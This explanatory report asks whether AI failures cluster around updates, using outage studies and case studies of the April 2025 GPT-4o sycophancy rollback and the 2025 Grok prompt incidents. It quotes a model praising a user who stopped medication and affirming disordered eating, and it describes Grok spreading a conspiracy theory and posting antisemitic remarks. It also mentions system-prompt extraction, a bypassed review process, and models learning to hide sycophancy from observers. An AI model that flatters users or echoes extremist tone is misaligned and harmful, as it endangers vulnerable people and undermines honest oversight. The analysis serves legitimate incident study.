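# Do AI safety failures cluster around model updates?

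## What outage data say about changes, and what counts as a change to an AI model

Engineers who run large online services tend to believe that most outages start with a change their own company made, such as new code, a new setting or a new version. The *Introduction* to Google's book on site reliability engineering (the discipline of keeping such services running) puts the share at roughly 70%. AI chatbots are online services too, and their developers change them often, sometimes with bad results. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. Other AI failures have come from systems with no recent changes. If harmful behaviour does tend to follow updates, developers know when to watch most closely and when to keep the old version available. If it doesn't, much of it will occur even when developers release updates carefully.

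The 70% figure comes from Benjamin Treynor Sloss, the Google vice-president who founded the company's site reliability teams. Treynor Sloss wrote the chapter and also published the passage separately as *Tenets of SRE* (2017). The figure appears in a single sentence, without a count of outages, dates or an explanation of how anyone decided that a change was to blame. The chapter also defines "change" broadly. Its earlier examples are a new configuration, a new feature launch and "a new type of user traffic", which can arrive without anyone at the company doing anything.

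Although 70% of outages came from changes, the share of changes that lead to an outage can be tiny at a company that makes thousands of changes a day.

After a significant incident, Google's engineers write a postmortem, an account of what went wrong and why, on a template that records the trigger and the root cause separately. Google's later *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, an appendix to a companion workbook, breaks down the triggers in a sample of thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017.

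| Trigger | Share |
|---|---|
| Binary push (a release of new software) | 37% |
| Configuration push (a release of new settings) | 31% |
| Change in how users behave | 9% |
| Pipelines that process data | 6% |
| Change at a service provider | 5% |
| Gradual loss of performance | 5% |
| Managing capacity | 5% |
| Hardware | 2% |

The two kinds of push add up to 68%, close to Treynor Sloss's figure, though Google does not say whether the same reports lie behind both. Counting changes in user behaviour as well, as Treynor Sloss's wider definition would, gives 77%. Counting changes at service providers on top of that gives 82%. (The eight shares add up to exactly 100%, so Google seems to have left rarer triggers out of the total.)

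A trigger is the event after which a failure appeared, while the underlying cause is the reason the system could fail in that way. A push often triggers a failure by exposing an old bug or a gap in testing. Google's list of root causes differs considerably from its list of triggers. Software faults are the most common root cause, at 41%, followed by failures of the development process at 20% and complex system behaviour at 17%. Poor deployment planning accounts for less than 7%.

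### Why other studies reach other figures

In *Incidents* (2019), Subbu Allamaraju found that changes triggered about a third of the total harm to customers from incidents at a large company, and that software deployments made up about half of that third. Allamaraju spent several weeks in late 2018 reading the records of several hundred incidents and sorting them by trigger. The result differs from Google's partly because Allamaraju weighted incidents by customer impact, while Google counted outages. Unexplained incidents probably account for another part of the gap. More than 40% of the incidents in Allamaraju's sample cleared up by themselves while people were still investigating, and Allamaraju notes that such incidents don't get a postmortem. Google's sample consists of postmortems, so it likely leaves them out.

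A few months earlier, Allamaraju had examined a smaller sample of just over 100 critical incidents from one part of the business and found that a change had preceded more than two-thirds of them. Allamaraju concluded that changes had triggered these incidents, but a change can precede an incident without causing it. The company was making a few thousand changes every working day, so almost any moment on a weekday came shortly after a change. Allamaraju also reports anecdotally that there are few incidents over long weekends and holidays, when staff make few changes. This is in principle better evidence because it compares periods of many changes with periods of few, although customers may also behave differently on holidays.

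Google's network engineers ran into the same difficulty. In *Evolve or Die*, Govindan, Minei and colleagues (2016) reviewed 103 postmortems of network failures from a two-year period. In nearly 70 of them, a management operation, such as an upgrade, a repair or a software rollout, was in progress on the part of the network that failed. This links failures to changes much more closely than knowing only that some change came first. But operations were frequent, with 58 scheduled in a typical week, and they note that the operation was not always the root cause. They also warn against dividing failures by operations to get a failure rate, because the postmortems omit repeats of known failures and the schedule omits some automated operations.

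*CAPA* (Liu, Scott and colleagues, 2024) reports that at least 58% of outages in Google's data-centre networks since 2018 resulted from management operations. Google built a layer of software between its engineers and the network that limits how many operations can run at once, blocks each one until traffic has moved out of the way, and can quickly undo some of them. The yearly rate of incidents then fell by more than 73%. If the operations had merely happened to be under way when networks failed, restricting them should have made little difference. Some of the drop came from another part of the same project, which stopped faults from spreading between data centres, and unrelated improvements may also have contributed. This is still the best evidence in this group that changes cause outages.

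People outside a company know far less about what causes its outages. *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016) used news reports and public postmortems to study 597 outages at 32 internet services between 2009 and 2015. For 355 of them, the reports gave no cause. Upgrades made up 16% of the identified causes and configuration problems 10%. An outage can have several causes, so the share of outages involving either one is higher. Of the 242 outages with at least one known cause, 81, or about a third, involved an upgrade or a configuration problem. The real share could well be higher, since a bug in a public report may have arrived with an update the report didn't mention. Anyone who studies AI failures from public sources has the same problem.

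Most of these studies also give each outage a single cause or a short label, which hides other contributing factors. For *AutoARTS*, Dogga, Bansal and colleagues spent more than four person-years recording every factor that contributed to 2,051 serious incidents at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. They found an average of about 3.6 factors per incident. In one case, a single customer sent sixty times the load that a service could handle, and the original report listed load as the cause. But the service also had no limit on requests, failed to release resources when requests failed, and had no alarm for the early signs. Fixing any of these could have prevented the outage. Deployment problems contributed to 20% of the incidents and bugs in code changes to 25%, with some overlap. Dogga and colleagues also checked 1,241 reports and found that engineers had chosen the wrong cause label in 29%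 of them, so differences of ten percentage points between studies don't mean much.

### Outages at AI services

Two studies from Microsoft cover services that run AI models. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents from June 2020 to February 2024. Among the severe ones, infrastructure problems caused 27.2%, configuration problems 24.5% and code bugs 21.5%; customers' and operators' errors caused the rest. Engineers resolved 15.2% of incidents by restoring earlier software or settings, which gives a rough minimum for the share that changes triggered.

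The group that Chen and colleagues call invalid inference, 14.5% of the total, is more relevant to AI safety. In these incidents the service ran without any error but gave a bad answer. Sometimes the model responded to a simple request with poor or inappropriate text, and sometimes a content filter let harmful text through or blocked harmless text. Users often find such problems before any monitor does. People rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of all the AI incidents, compared with 13.7% at Microsoft's other cloud services. The difference is partly because many of the AI products were immature.

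Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, sorted 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025 by the component that failed. About 60% were failures in the inference engine, the software that runs the model. They did not record whether each incident followed a change. About 74% of the incidents showed up as HTTP 500, the code a server returns when it fails to handle a request. When a chatbot gives dangerous advice, the server has handled the request successfully and returns no such code. This is the main reason to be careful about applying the 70% figure to AI behaviour.

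### The parts of a deployed model

A product such as ChatGPT or Claude consists of several parts, and the model in the strict sense is one of them.

A model's *weights* are the learned numbers, billions of them in a large model, that it uses to predict what comes next from the text so far. Training on a large body of text produces a base model, and *post-training* then shapes how it answers and acts. After that, the weights normally stay fixed until the developer replaces them with another set in a product, which is a *version transition*. Developers learn what has changed mostly by testing, because nobody can read the differences between two sets of weights the way engineers can compare two versions of an ordinary program line by line.

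The *system prompt* is a set of instructions, written in ordinary text, that the operator places before every conversation. It may cover the tone to take, the subjects to avoid and the tools the model can use. An employee can rewrite it in minutes without a training run, and the model may behave quite differently in the next conversation.

The *harness* is the software around the model. It selects which earlier messages, documents or stored memories the model receives, runs tools such as web search, and sets defaults, such as how long the model may reason before it answers. A change to any of these alters the information, tools or settings the model works with.

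*Filters* check the user's message, the model's reply, or both, and can block either. Filters are usually separate programs, often smaller models. If the operator loosens a filter, users may see text that the model was already producing.

Serving hardware and software do the computing. In the system that Ranganathan and colleagues describe, a gateway receives the request, a load balancer sends it to a machine with spare capacity, and the inference engine loads the weights and generates the reply on graphics processors. The engine also applies the sampling settings, which govern how the system picks each word from the likely ones. Chen and colleagues report that faulty processors can make a model return gibberish, so trouble at this level can affect the content of replies as well as their speed.

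Any of these parts can change while the model's name stays the same. Even the weights can change, as they did when OpenAI updated GPT-4o. Developers also commonly release a new model on the same day as a new system prompt and a new harness, so a failure in the following week has several possible causes.

### Regressions, latent faults and cautious releases

A *regression* is a behaviour that is worse in a new version than in the one it replaces. For example, bad medical advice from a model is a fault, but it is a regression only if the previous version gave better advice.

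A *latent fault* is present from release but does harm only later, when use or circumstances trigger it. *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, by Walcer, Guliani and colleagues, gives an example from Google's network in March 2020. A shift in traffic patterns triggered an unknown bug in one model of networking device. Because Google used that device across the network, the bug caused a substantial regional outage. Dogga and colleagues found that latent bugs caused 7% of incidents at Azure, while bugs introduced by code changes caused more than three times as many.

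One way operators limit the damage from a bad change is a *canary release*, in which they give the new version to a small share of traffic and compare it with the old one before going further. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a faulty release that fails 20% of the requests it receives. If only 5% of traffic goes to it, the overall failure rate is 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%, and engineers can stop the release there. Google advises running the old and new versions at the same time, because a comparison of last week with this week mixes the effect of the release with everything else that happened in between. For a chatbot, the harder part is choosing what to compare, since a change in its tone or judgement won't show up in error rates.

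A *staged rollout* widens access in stages, with a decision at each one. It may include a *soak period*, a fixed wait at one stage that gives slow problems time to appear. A *feature flag* is a switch that turns a change on or off without a new release. Chen and colleagues describe a Microsoft fix that strips out invisible characters, which an attacker could use to slip hidden instructions into a request. Microsoft put the fix behind a feature flag so that engineers can turn it on or off.

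*Rollback* returns a service to its earlier version. It works well for regressions, because the earlier version was by definition better at whatever regressed. It is much less useful for a latent fault, because it helps only if the earlier version lacks the fault.

### The narrow question and the broad one

The question of whether AI failures cluster around updates has a narrow and a broad version. The narrow question is whether failures follow version transitions, when new weights replace old ones. The broad question is whether they follow changes of any kind, including changes to prompts, harnesses, filters, hardware and features. A string of failures after edits to a system prompt would support answering yes to the broad question, but it wouldn't help answer the narrow one.

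The broad question has the same weakness as Allamaraju's sample. If a company changes something every day, every failure comes within a day of a change, which is uninformative unless we also know how often changes happen without a failure. New weights are released less often and usually with a public date, so a cluster of failures around them would be more informative. But counting only announced versions will miss many changes. Treynor Sloss writes that when a company puts every launch through a strict review, its developers have fewer "launches" and more "flag flips" and "incremental updates". An AI company's list of releases may understate its changes for similar reasons, or because nobody thinks a reworded prompt needs an announcement.

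Dates complicate both questions because a fault can enter a system well before it does harm. Allamaraju describes two network switches that were supposed to have identical settings so that either could take over from the other. The settings on one of them drifted. Months later the other switch failed, the first could not take over, and the network went down, although nobody had changed anything that day. This outage would count as a hardware failure if classified by its trigger, but as a months-old configuration error if classified by its underlying cause.

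The gap can be just as long with AI models. A new version might be bad at some rare kind of conversation, but half a year could pass before anyone has that conversation and reports the failure. Dated by when the harm occurred, the failure would not appear to follow an update. Dating it by when the fault was introduced ties it to an update, but that is true of every fault in a model's weights, because each came with some version. The useful test is therefore whether the previous version would have handled the same conversation better.

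## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

OpenAI itself concluded that GPT-4o had behaved better before the April 2025 update. The update made the model more *sycophantic*, meaning that it praised users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. A week after the release, the company published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a detailed account of how it trained, reviewed and withdrew the update.

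The update counts as a version transition because each of OpenAI's main updates to GPT-4o involved new post-training. OpenAI counted five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since it entered ChatGPT in May 2024.

### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff expected it to be fairly subtle and told users little about it. The 25 April entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and maths, and "subtle changes to the way it responds".

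Complaints about flattery appeared on social media almost at once. By Saturday Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had conceded that the model "glazes too much" (slang for flattering people), according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). Staff monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they rewrote the system prompt as a quick first fix. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the earlier version first, and paying users followed on Tuesday.

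The system prompt was suspected as a cause for a few days, but OpenAI later said that its instruction to try to match the user's "vibe" wasn't to blame, and other observers noted that this wording had been there for much longer. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had extracted the prompt from before and after the Sunday patch, and the software developer Simon Willison compared the two (Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*). The old prompt contained the "vibe" instruction, while the new one told the model to be direct and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, had also written that the launch prompt had unintended effects. If the prompt had been the cause, the case would be relevant only to the broad question of whether failures cluster around changes of any kind.

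The patch makes the rollback harder to interpret. OpenAI also adjusted the prompt for the version that stayed in service, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). After the rollback, users had the old weights with new instructions, so some of the improvement may have come from the instructions.

### What users received

The most worrying answers went to people who described a risky decision. CNN (2025) reported that when one user said they had stopped taking their medication and begun a spiritual awakening, ChatGPT replied "I am so proud of you". OpenAI declined to discuss that case with the BBC, which also described a screenshot of ChatGPT praising someone for being angry at a person who had asked them for directions (Gerken, *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*). Another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger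 pangs and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger" (Bloomberg, cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*).

Other examples were just silly. A user claimed to have sacrificed three cows and two cats to save a toaster from a runaway trolley, and ChatGPT answered that this was not "wrong".

Several of these messages were jokes or tests, and the medication story comes from a user's own post. The exchanges show what the model could say to someone in trouble, but they don't establish that it hurt anyone that weekend. The news reports also don't include the previous version's answers to the same messages. The evidence for a regression is mainly the sudden increase in complaints and OpenAI's finding that the update was noticeably more sycophantic. The company acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model was fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions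 and reinforcing negative emotions.

### How the training produced flattery

OpenAI post-trains its models in two main steps. The model first learns from a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. In the second step, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to prompts and a set of *reward signals* scores them. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. One signal may reflect whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe and another whether users like it. The weight of each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

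OpenAI combined several candidate changes in the April update, including better use of user feedback, better memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are informative, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

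Some invented numbers show how changes can be harmless alone and harmful together. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have 20%, the totals are:

- honest: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74
- flattering: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66

Training then favours honesty. With weights of 60% and 40%, the honest answer gets 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72, so training favours flattery. The change happens when user ratings reach a third of the weight. If two changes each moved 20 percentage points of weight to user ratings, each would pass when tested alone, but the combination would fail.

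OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The account gives no actual weights, and no results from training runs that left out one change at a time, which would test the explanation directly. The role of memory is especially unclear, because OpenAI had seen memories of earlier conversations make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

It is also unclear how new the use of thumbs ratings was. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using them this way for the first time, since it had collected them for a couple of years. But OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes such ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models. The April signal may have supplemented an existing use of the ratings.

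### Why the review passed it

OpenAI had four kinds of check for a model like this one, and none of them stopped the launch.

*Offline evaluations* test a model on fixed sets of prompts before users see it. OpenAI's covered maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good, including those on behaviour. But no evaluation in the deployment process tracked sycophancy. The omission is hard to excuse, because the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, already included a rule against sycophancy. Anthropic, a rival developer, had built a sycophancy test in 2022, according to a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). OpenAI had started work on its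 own tests but hadn't finished them.

OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users, which doesn't cover someone who says they have stopped taking their medication. OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health, but didn't explain in its account why those tests found no problem. Perhaps the test prompts mostly asked for information or help, whereas the users in the screenshots were asking for approval. OpenAI used tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block releases. It reserved red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, for frontier models and risky new products.

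The expert spot checks, which staff call "vibe checks", came closest to catching the fault. In these checks, experienced model designers talk to the new model and judge how it behaves. OpenAI says that some testers felt the model was slightly off, but that testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing and some were more concerned about tone and style. Employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries say the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users with over-the-top language, and set up a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the decision-makers had a more specific warning than OpenAI describes.

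The last check was an *A/B test*, in which a small number of users got the new version while others kept the old one. OpenAI compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers users preferred, and usage. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company had narrowed many candidates to a handful, and that the one staff called HH did best because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. OpenAI launched HH because of this result, despite the testers' doubts, and later called that the wrong decision.

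The A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked, because the test counted thumbs-up ratings among its measures of success and training had already rewarded the model for earning them. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in both training and the test.

### Whether OpenAI launched too early

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former technology officials from US government agencies, argues that the release was premature. It points out that in May 2024 OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, which worked on the safety of future systems, and that two weeks before the update the Financial Times reported large cuts in the time and resources for safety testing. Both facts are suggestive, but neither is about this update. More time for the same tests probably wouldn't have helped, since none of them measured sycophancy.

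OpenAI's unfinished sycophancy tests are better evidence of haste. The company knew sycophancy was a risk, was already building a way to measure it, and had heard from experts that this model felt wrong. It could have held the update until the tests were ready. OpenAI also went from a small A/B test to all users in about a day, on a service that 500 million people used each week, and describes no period of observation in between.

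By the standards of online services, OpenAI recovered reasonably quickly from a fault that produces no error messages. It patched the prompt within about two days of completing the rollout and restored the old weights about two days after that. It then explained the failure in detail, in an account that Willison likened to a good outage postmortem.

OpenAI recovered quickly partly because the flattery was so blatant. A subtler version of the fault could have lasted much longer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that training a model not to be sycophantic might only teach it to avoid sycophancy when people would notice (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*).

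The model that OpenAI restored may also have been sycophantic, though more subtly. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, which would include the one from late March. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back to this March version, known internally as GG, because anything older would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. (*The User Is Always… a Genius!* says instead that the company went back to a version from November 2024. Hill and Valentino-DeVries's account is more likely, because they had access to staff and OpenAI said it had restored the previous version.) The rollback therefore removed the sycophancy that the April update had added but left what was already there, and some of the harm from long conversations with GPT-4o came before or after the four days in April.

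The update clearly made the sycophancy worse, and OpenAI traced the deterioration to training, so this is an example of a failure that followed a version change. But the case is limited evidence about clustering, because dating the whole problem to 25 April would make it look more sudden than it was.

### What OpenAI promised and what followed

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI promised to:

- add sycophancy tests to the deployment process
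- treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results look good
- give more weight to spot checks by expert testers
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and better measure whether models follow the Model Spec
- let volunteers try some models in an "alpha" phase before launch
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

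OpenAI was using sycophancy tests by August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default. The GPT-5 *system card*, the safety report published with the model, includes sycophancy scores on a fixed set of messages that resemble real traffic, where lower is better. GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052, and its slower reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, the fast model's replies were sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o's for free users and 75% less often for paying users.

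OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. A model should do well on a test that resembles its training, so the drop in sycophancy in real conversations is more convincing than the test result. The card compares GPT-5 with the latest GPT-4o and gives no score for the withdrawn update, so it doesn't show how large the April regression was.

In October 2025 OpenAI published safety results on related behaviour for two versions of GPT-5's default model, from 15 August and 3 October, although it had earlier described system cards as something for big launches. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August 2026 update, reports no separate sycophancy test, but it does cover long conversations in which a simulated user brings up self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance on the chatbot. In the self-harm conversations, which OpenAI made deliberately difficult,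 90.1% of replies from the new GPT-5.6 Sol complied with its policies, down from 96.7% for the previous default model. OpenAI still released the model, noting that it had seen no increase in bad replies in online experiments. As in April 2025, it gave more weight to a good result with live users than to a warning from another test, but this time the online experiments measured the bad replies themselves.

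OpenAI has only partly kept its promise about communication. When it updated GPT-4o in August 2024, it admitted that it couldn't say exactly how the answers differed. Its more recent release notes are often specific. In March 2026, for example, it wrote that GPT-5.3 Instant would use fewer teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe". But the notes for that update and for similar ones in February and May 2026 list no known limitations. In February 2026 OpenAI also disclosed that it had unintentionally shortened one of GPT-5.2's reasoning settings 25 days earlier. The notes don't mention an alpha phase, though OpenAI could have run one anyway.

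One entry from June 2025 suggests that monitoring after release can work. OpenAI withdrew an update to o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, less than a week after deploying it, because automated tools had detected an increase in content flags. The update was meant to improve the length of the model's answers. It was the second update OpenAI had withdrawn in six weeks, and this time the company credited its own monitoring rather than users' complaints.

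Nearly all the evidence about these reforms comes from OpenAI. In July 2025 Georgetown Law noted that the company had not arranged for anyone independent to verify its fixes, and asked who had authorised the April launch and how the update had scored on internal tests. State investigators may eventually learn the answers. On 12 June 2026 a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy and other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

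## Changes to Grok's instructions in 2025

The GPT-4o update changed the model's weights. Within the next three months, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, also suddenly got worse twice, and both times xAI blamed a change to the model's instructions. The bad replies appeared on X, the social network Musk owns, where users can tag @grok in a post and get a public answer.

In a smaller incident in February 2025, users reading Grok's system prompt found a line telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, and that xAI removed it once people pointed it out. Nothing inside the company had stopped the edit, and outsiders could find it only because they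 could read the prompt, but Babuschkin thought the episode showed the system "working as it should". xAI had released Grok 3 about a week earlier, so anyone going by dates alone would have counted this as a failure after a version transition.

### The "white genocide" replies of May 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May, someone edited the prompt of the Grok bot that answers on X. That day Grok began to bring up "white genocide", a conspiracy theory about the killing of white people in South Africa, in unrelated conversations. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes how one user asked about a baseball player's salary and Grok explained the theory and an anti-apartheid song. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Grok also engaged in Holocaust denial that month.

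Users noticed first, because the replies were public and bizarre. The replies stopped within a few hours and someone deleted many of them, but xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. On Thursday night, it said when the edit was made, but not when it was reversed. According to xAI, the edit was an instruction for Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic", which broke company policy. xAI already required a colleague to approve prompt changes through code review, but said that this process "was circumvented" (Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025)). So at least one person could change the instructions behind @grok's replies to every user without anyone else's approval.

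xAI didn't name that person or publish the line. Grok produced a supposed copy when users asked for it, but a chatbot can invent such things, as *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* warns. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* guessed that Musk was responsible, while admitting that it had no proof.

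xAI promised three things: to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code; to add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review; and to set up a team that would watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed.

### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

The July incident followed two changes made a few days apart. On 4 July Musk announced that Grok had improved "significantly". Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over that weekend xAI added a line to the published prompt telling Grok to "not shy away" from politically incorrect claims. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July, xAI updated code in the software that prepares @grok's input. On Tuesday Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks.

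xAI blamed the second change. Its full statement, which survives on a web page called *Groks instructies*, explains that the update unexpectedly added a set of old instructions that the company had stopped using. Engineers ran *ablations*, tests that take out one piece at a time to see which piece matters, and found three lines responsible. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend" politically correct people. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values and to go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones.

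The old instructions were live for just over 16 hours. xAI's staff noticed bad replies on Tuesday morning and switched @grok off at 3:13 p.m. They then deleted the instructions, restructured the system and simulated the threads that had triggered the bad replies to check that the problem was gone. People could still use Grok in a private tab during the shutdown, according to KION, a local California news station. xAI said that the fault had affected no other service.

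The published "politically incorrect" line could also explain the outbreak. NPR reported that xAI removed it on the same Tuesday, so the end of the outbreak doesn't show which change was to blame. The start is more informative, because the line had been in place for a day or two before the worst posts. A week later, xAI also brought back a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers (The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*), which it probably wouldn't have done if its ablations had shown that this permission was the cause. But the two changes may have worsened each other's effects, and xAI described its ablations without publishing the results.

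### Why a few lines can affect every conversation

The probability that a model gives a particular reply can be written as

p(reply | system prompt, conversation, weights)

Unlike the conversation, the system prompt and the weights are the same for everyone using a product, so a change to either can affect every reply. The prompt is much quicker to change, which is why OpenAI patched GPT-4o's prompt first.

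Developers also train models to follow the system prompt closely, and models are not very good at judging when an instruction applies. An employee with instructions about South Africa would probably not mention them to someone asking about baseball. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts" and are still just predicting the next word.

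The July lines were also present in every @grok conversation, but their effect depended on the thread. An instruction to match a thread's tone does little harm when people are discussing football, but it becomes dangerous when they are extremists or are trying to get the bot to misbehave. A quick test on ordinary questions could easily have missed this.

xAI's statement describes a fairly thorough testing process for new models. Staff first test the new weights alone, then connect them to @grok and test the whole system, including how the special prompt copes with the range of people who post on X. The process as described starts when a new model arrives. xAI also said that it follows "standard procedures" before releasing changes to @grok, but not whether anyone tested the 7 July update in this way. Its engineers didn't know that the update would alter the instructions, so they had little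 reason to check Grok's tone.

Nor would reading the lines necessarily have helped. A reviewer would probably have stopped the May edit, which pushed a political message. "Reply to the post just like a human" is the sort of thing any company might write, and its effect became clear only when the model used it in bad company. (Anthropic later had trouble with a similarly innocent-looking instruction, meant to make its coding tool Claude Code less wordy.)

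### How the May promises held up

The July failure came less than eight weeks after xAI made its promises, and it got past all three safeguards.

Publishing the prompt helps outsiders only if the model receives the same text. In July, old code added instructions that someone checking GitHub would presumably not have seen. The promised review covered edits to the prompt, but this edit was to software and changed the prompt as a side effect. Someone may have reviewed the code and missed this effect.

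The monitoring worked somewhat better, because xAI says its own staff noticed the problem on Tuesday morning. But the update had gone live at 11 p.m., when a round-the-clock team is most useful, and @grok kept posting until mid-afternoon. Even if staff noticed only just before noon, they took more than three hours to switch the bot off, which is slow when it was praising Hitler in public.

Members of the US Congress asked xAI that month which of the May checks it had put in place, and whether tests before either update had shown any warning signs (Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025)). In its July statement, xAI mentioned new monitoring systems and new steps before release but did not describe them.

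xAI was soon editing the prompt again. Grok 4, a new model that came out days after the antisemitic posts, had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web, found the jokes about the July incident and sometimes answered "MechaHitler". It also looked up Musk's opinions when users asked for its own. xAI responded with a new line requiring Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on what earlier versions had said, as Willison (2025) noted. So the embarrassing output of one prompt failure had reached a model with different weights, through its search tool.

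### Whether the weights were already prone to this

Another possibility is that the edits only exposed a problem in Grok's weights. Musk gave this view some support on 12 July, when he wrote that several hours of work on the system prompt had failed because "too much garbage" was coming from the underlying model (Maginative's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes for Grok’s antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025)).

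The model's weights don't explain the May incident well, because the edited instructions already contained the topic and Grok only had to follow them. On 13 May, the day before the edit, Musk shared a post claiming that a display of white crosses in South Africa stood for murdered white farmers. When users asked Grok whether this was true, it corrected the claim, saying that the crosses commemorated farmers of any race, according to Gizmodo. By the day after the incident, it was refusing to discuss the conspiracy theory.

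The July incident is harder to explain. None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, so that material came from somewhere else. Some came from users' posts, and Musk complained that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". But Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that in some cases Grok made Nazi references without any prompting. Those references are more likely to have come from the weights. Hall told NPR that the changes seemed to have encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic content, which was unsurprising in a model initially trained on unfiltered internet data.

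The New York Times ran the best outside test of how prompts affect Grok, putting 41 political questions to it under system prompts that xAI had used at different times. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics" under the prompt of 16 May. Under the prompt of 6 July, which asked for politically incorrect answers, it named the left. The Decoder reports that a business version without these instructions gave much more neutral answers, close to those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. This is good evidence that prompt edits alone can greatly change Grok's political answers, though the questions didn't cover antisemitism and the test probably didn't include the old instructions that were inadvertently added on 7 July.

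The results also show that it's easy to change a model's behaviour with a prompt but much harder to get exactly the change you want, which fits Musk's complaint. By 11 July the changes had moved more than half of Grok's answers to the right but about a third to the left, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025).

The July edit to Grok's instructions probably triggered the failure, but part of the underlying cause was that the model would imitate extremists when told to match their tone. The failure still counts as a regression in the product if the same weights handled the same threads better without the three lines, as xAI's ablations found. Both incidents support the idea that failures follow changes in the broad sense, including edits to instructions, but not the narrower idea that they follow new weights.

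A weakness in the model's weights would also persist after any one edit to Grok's instructions. In March 2026 X investigated another series of racist posts that Grok had written in response to users' prompts. The summary in the OECD's incident database, *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026), mentions no update beforehand, but it is short and could easily have left one out.

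### Sexualised image editing on X

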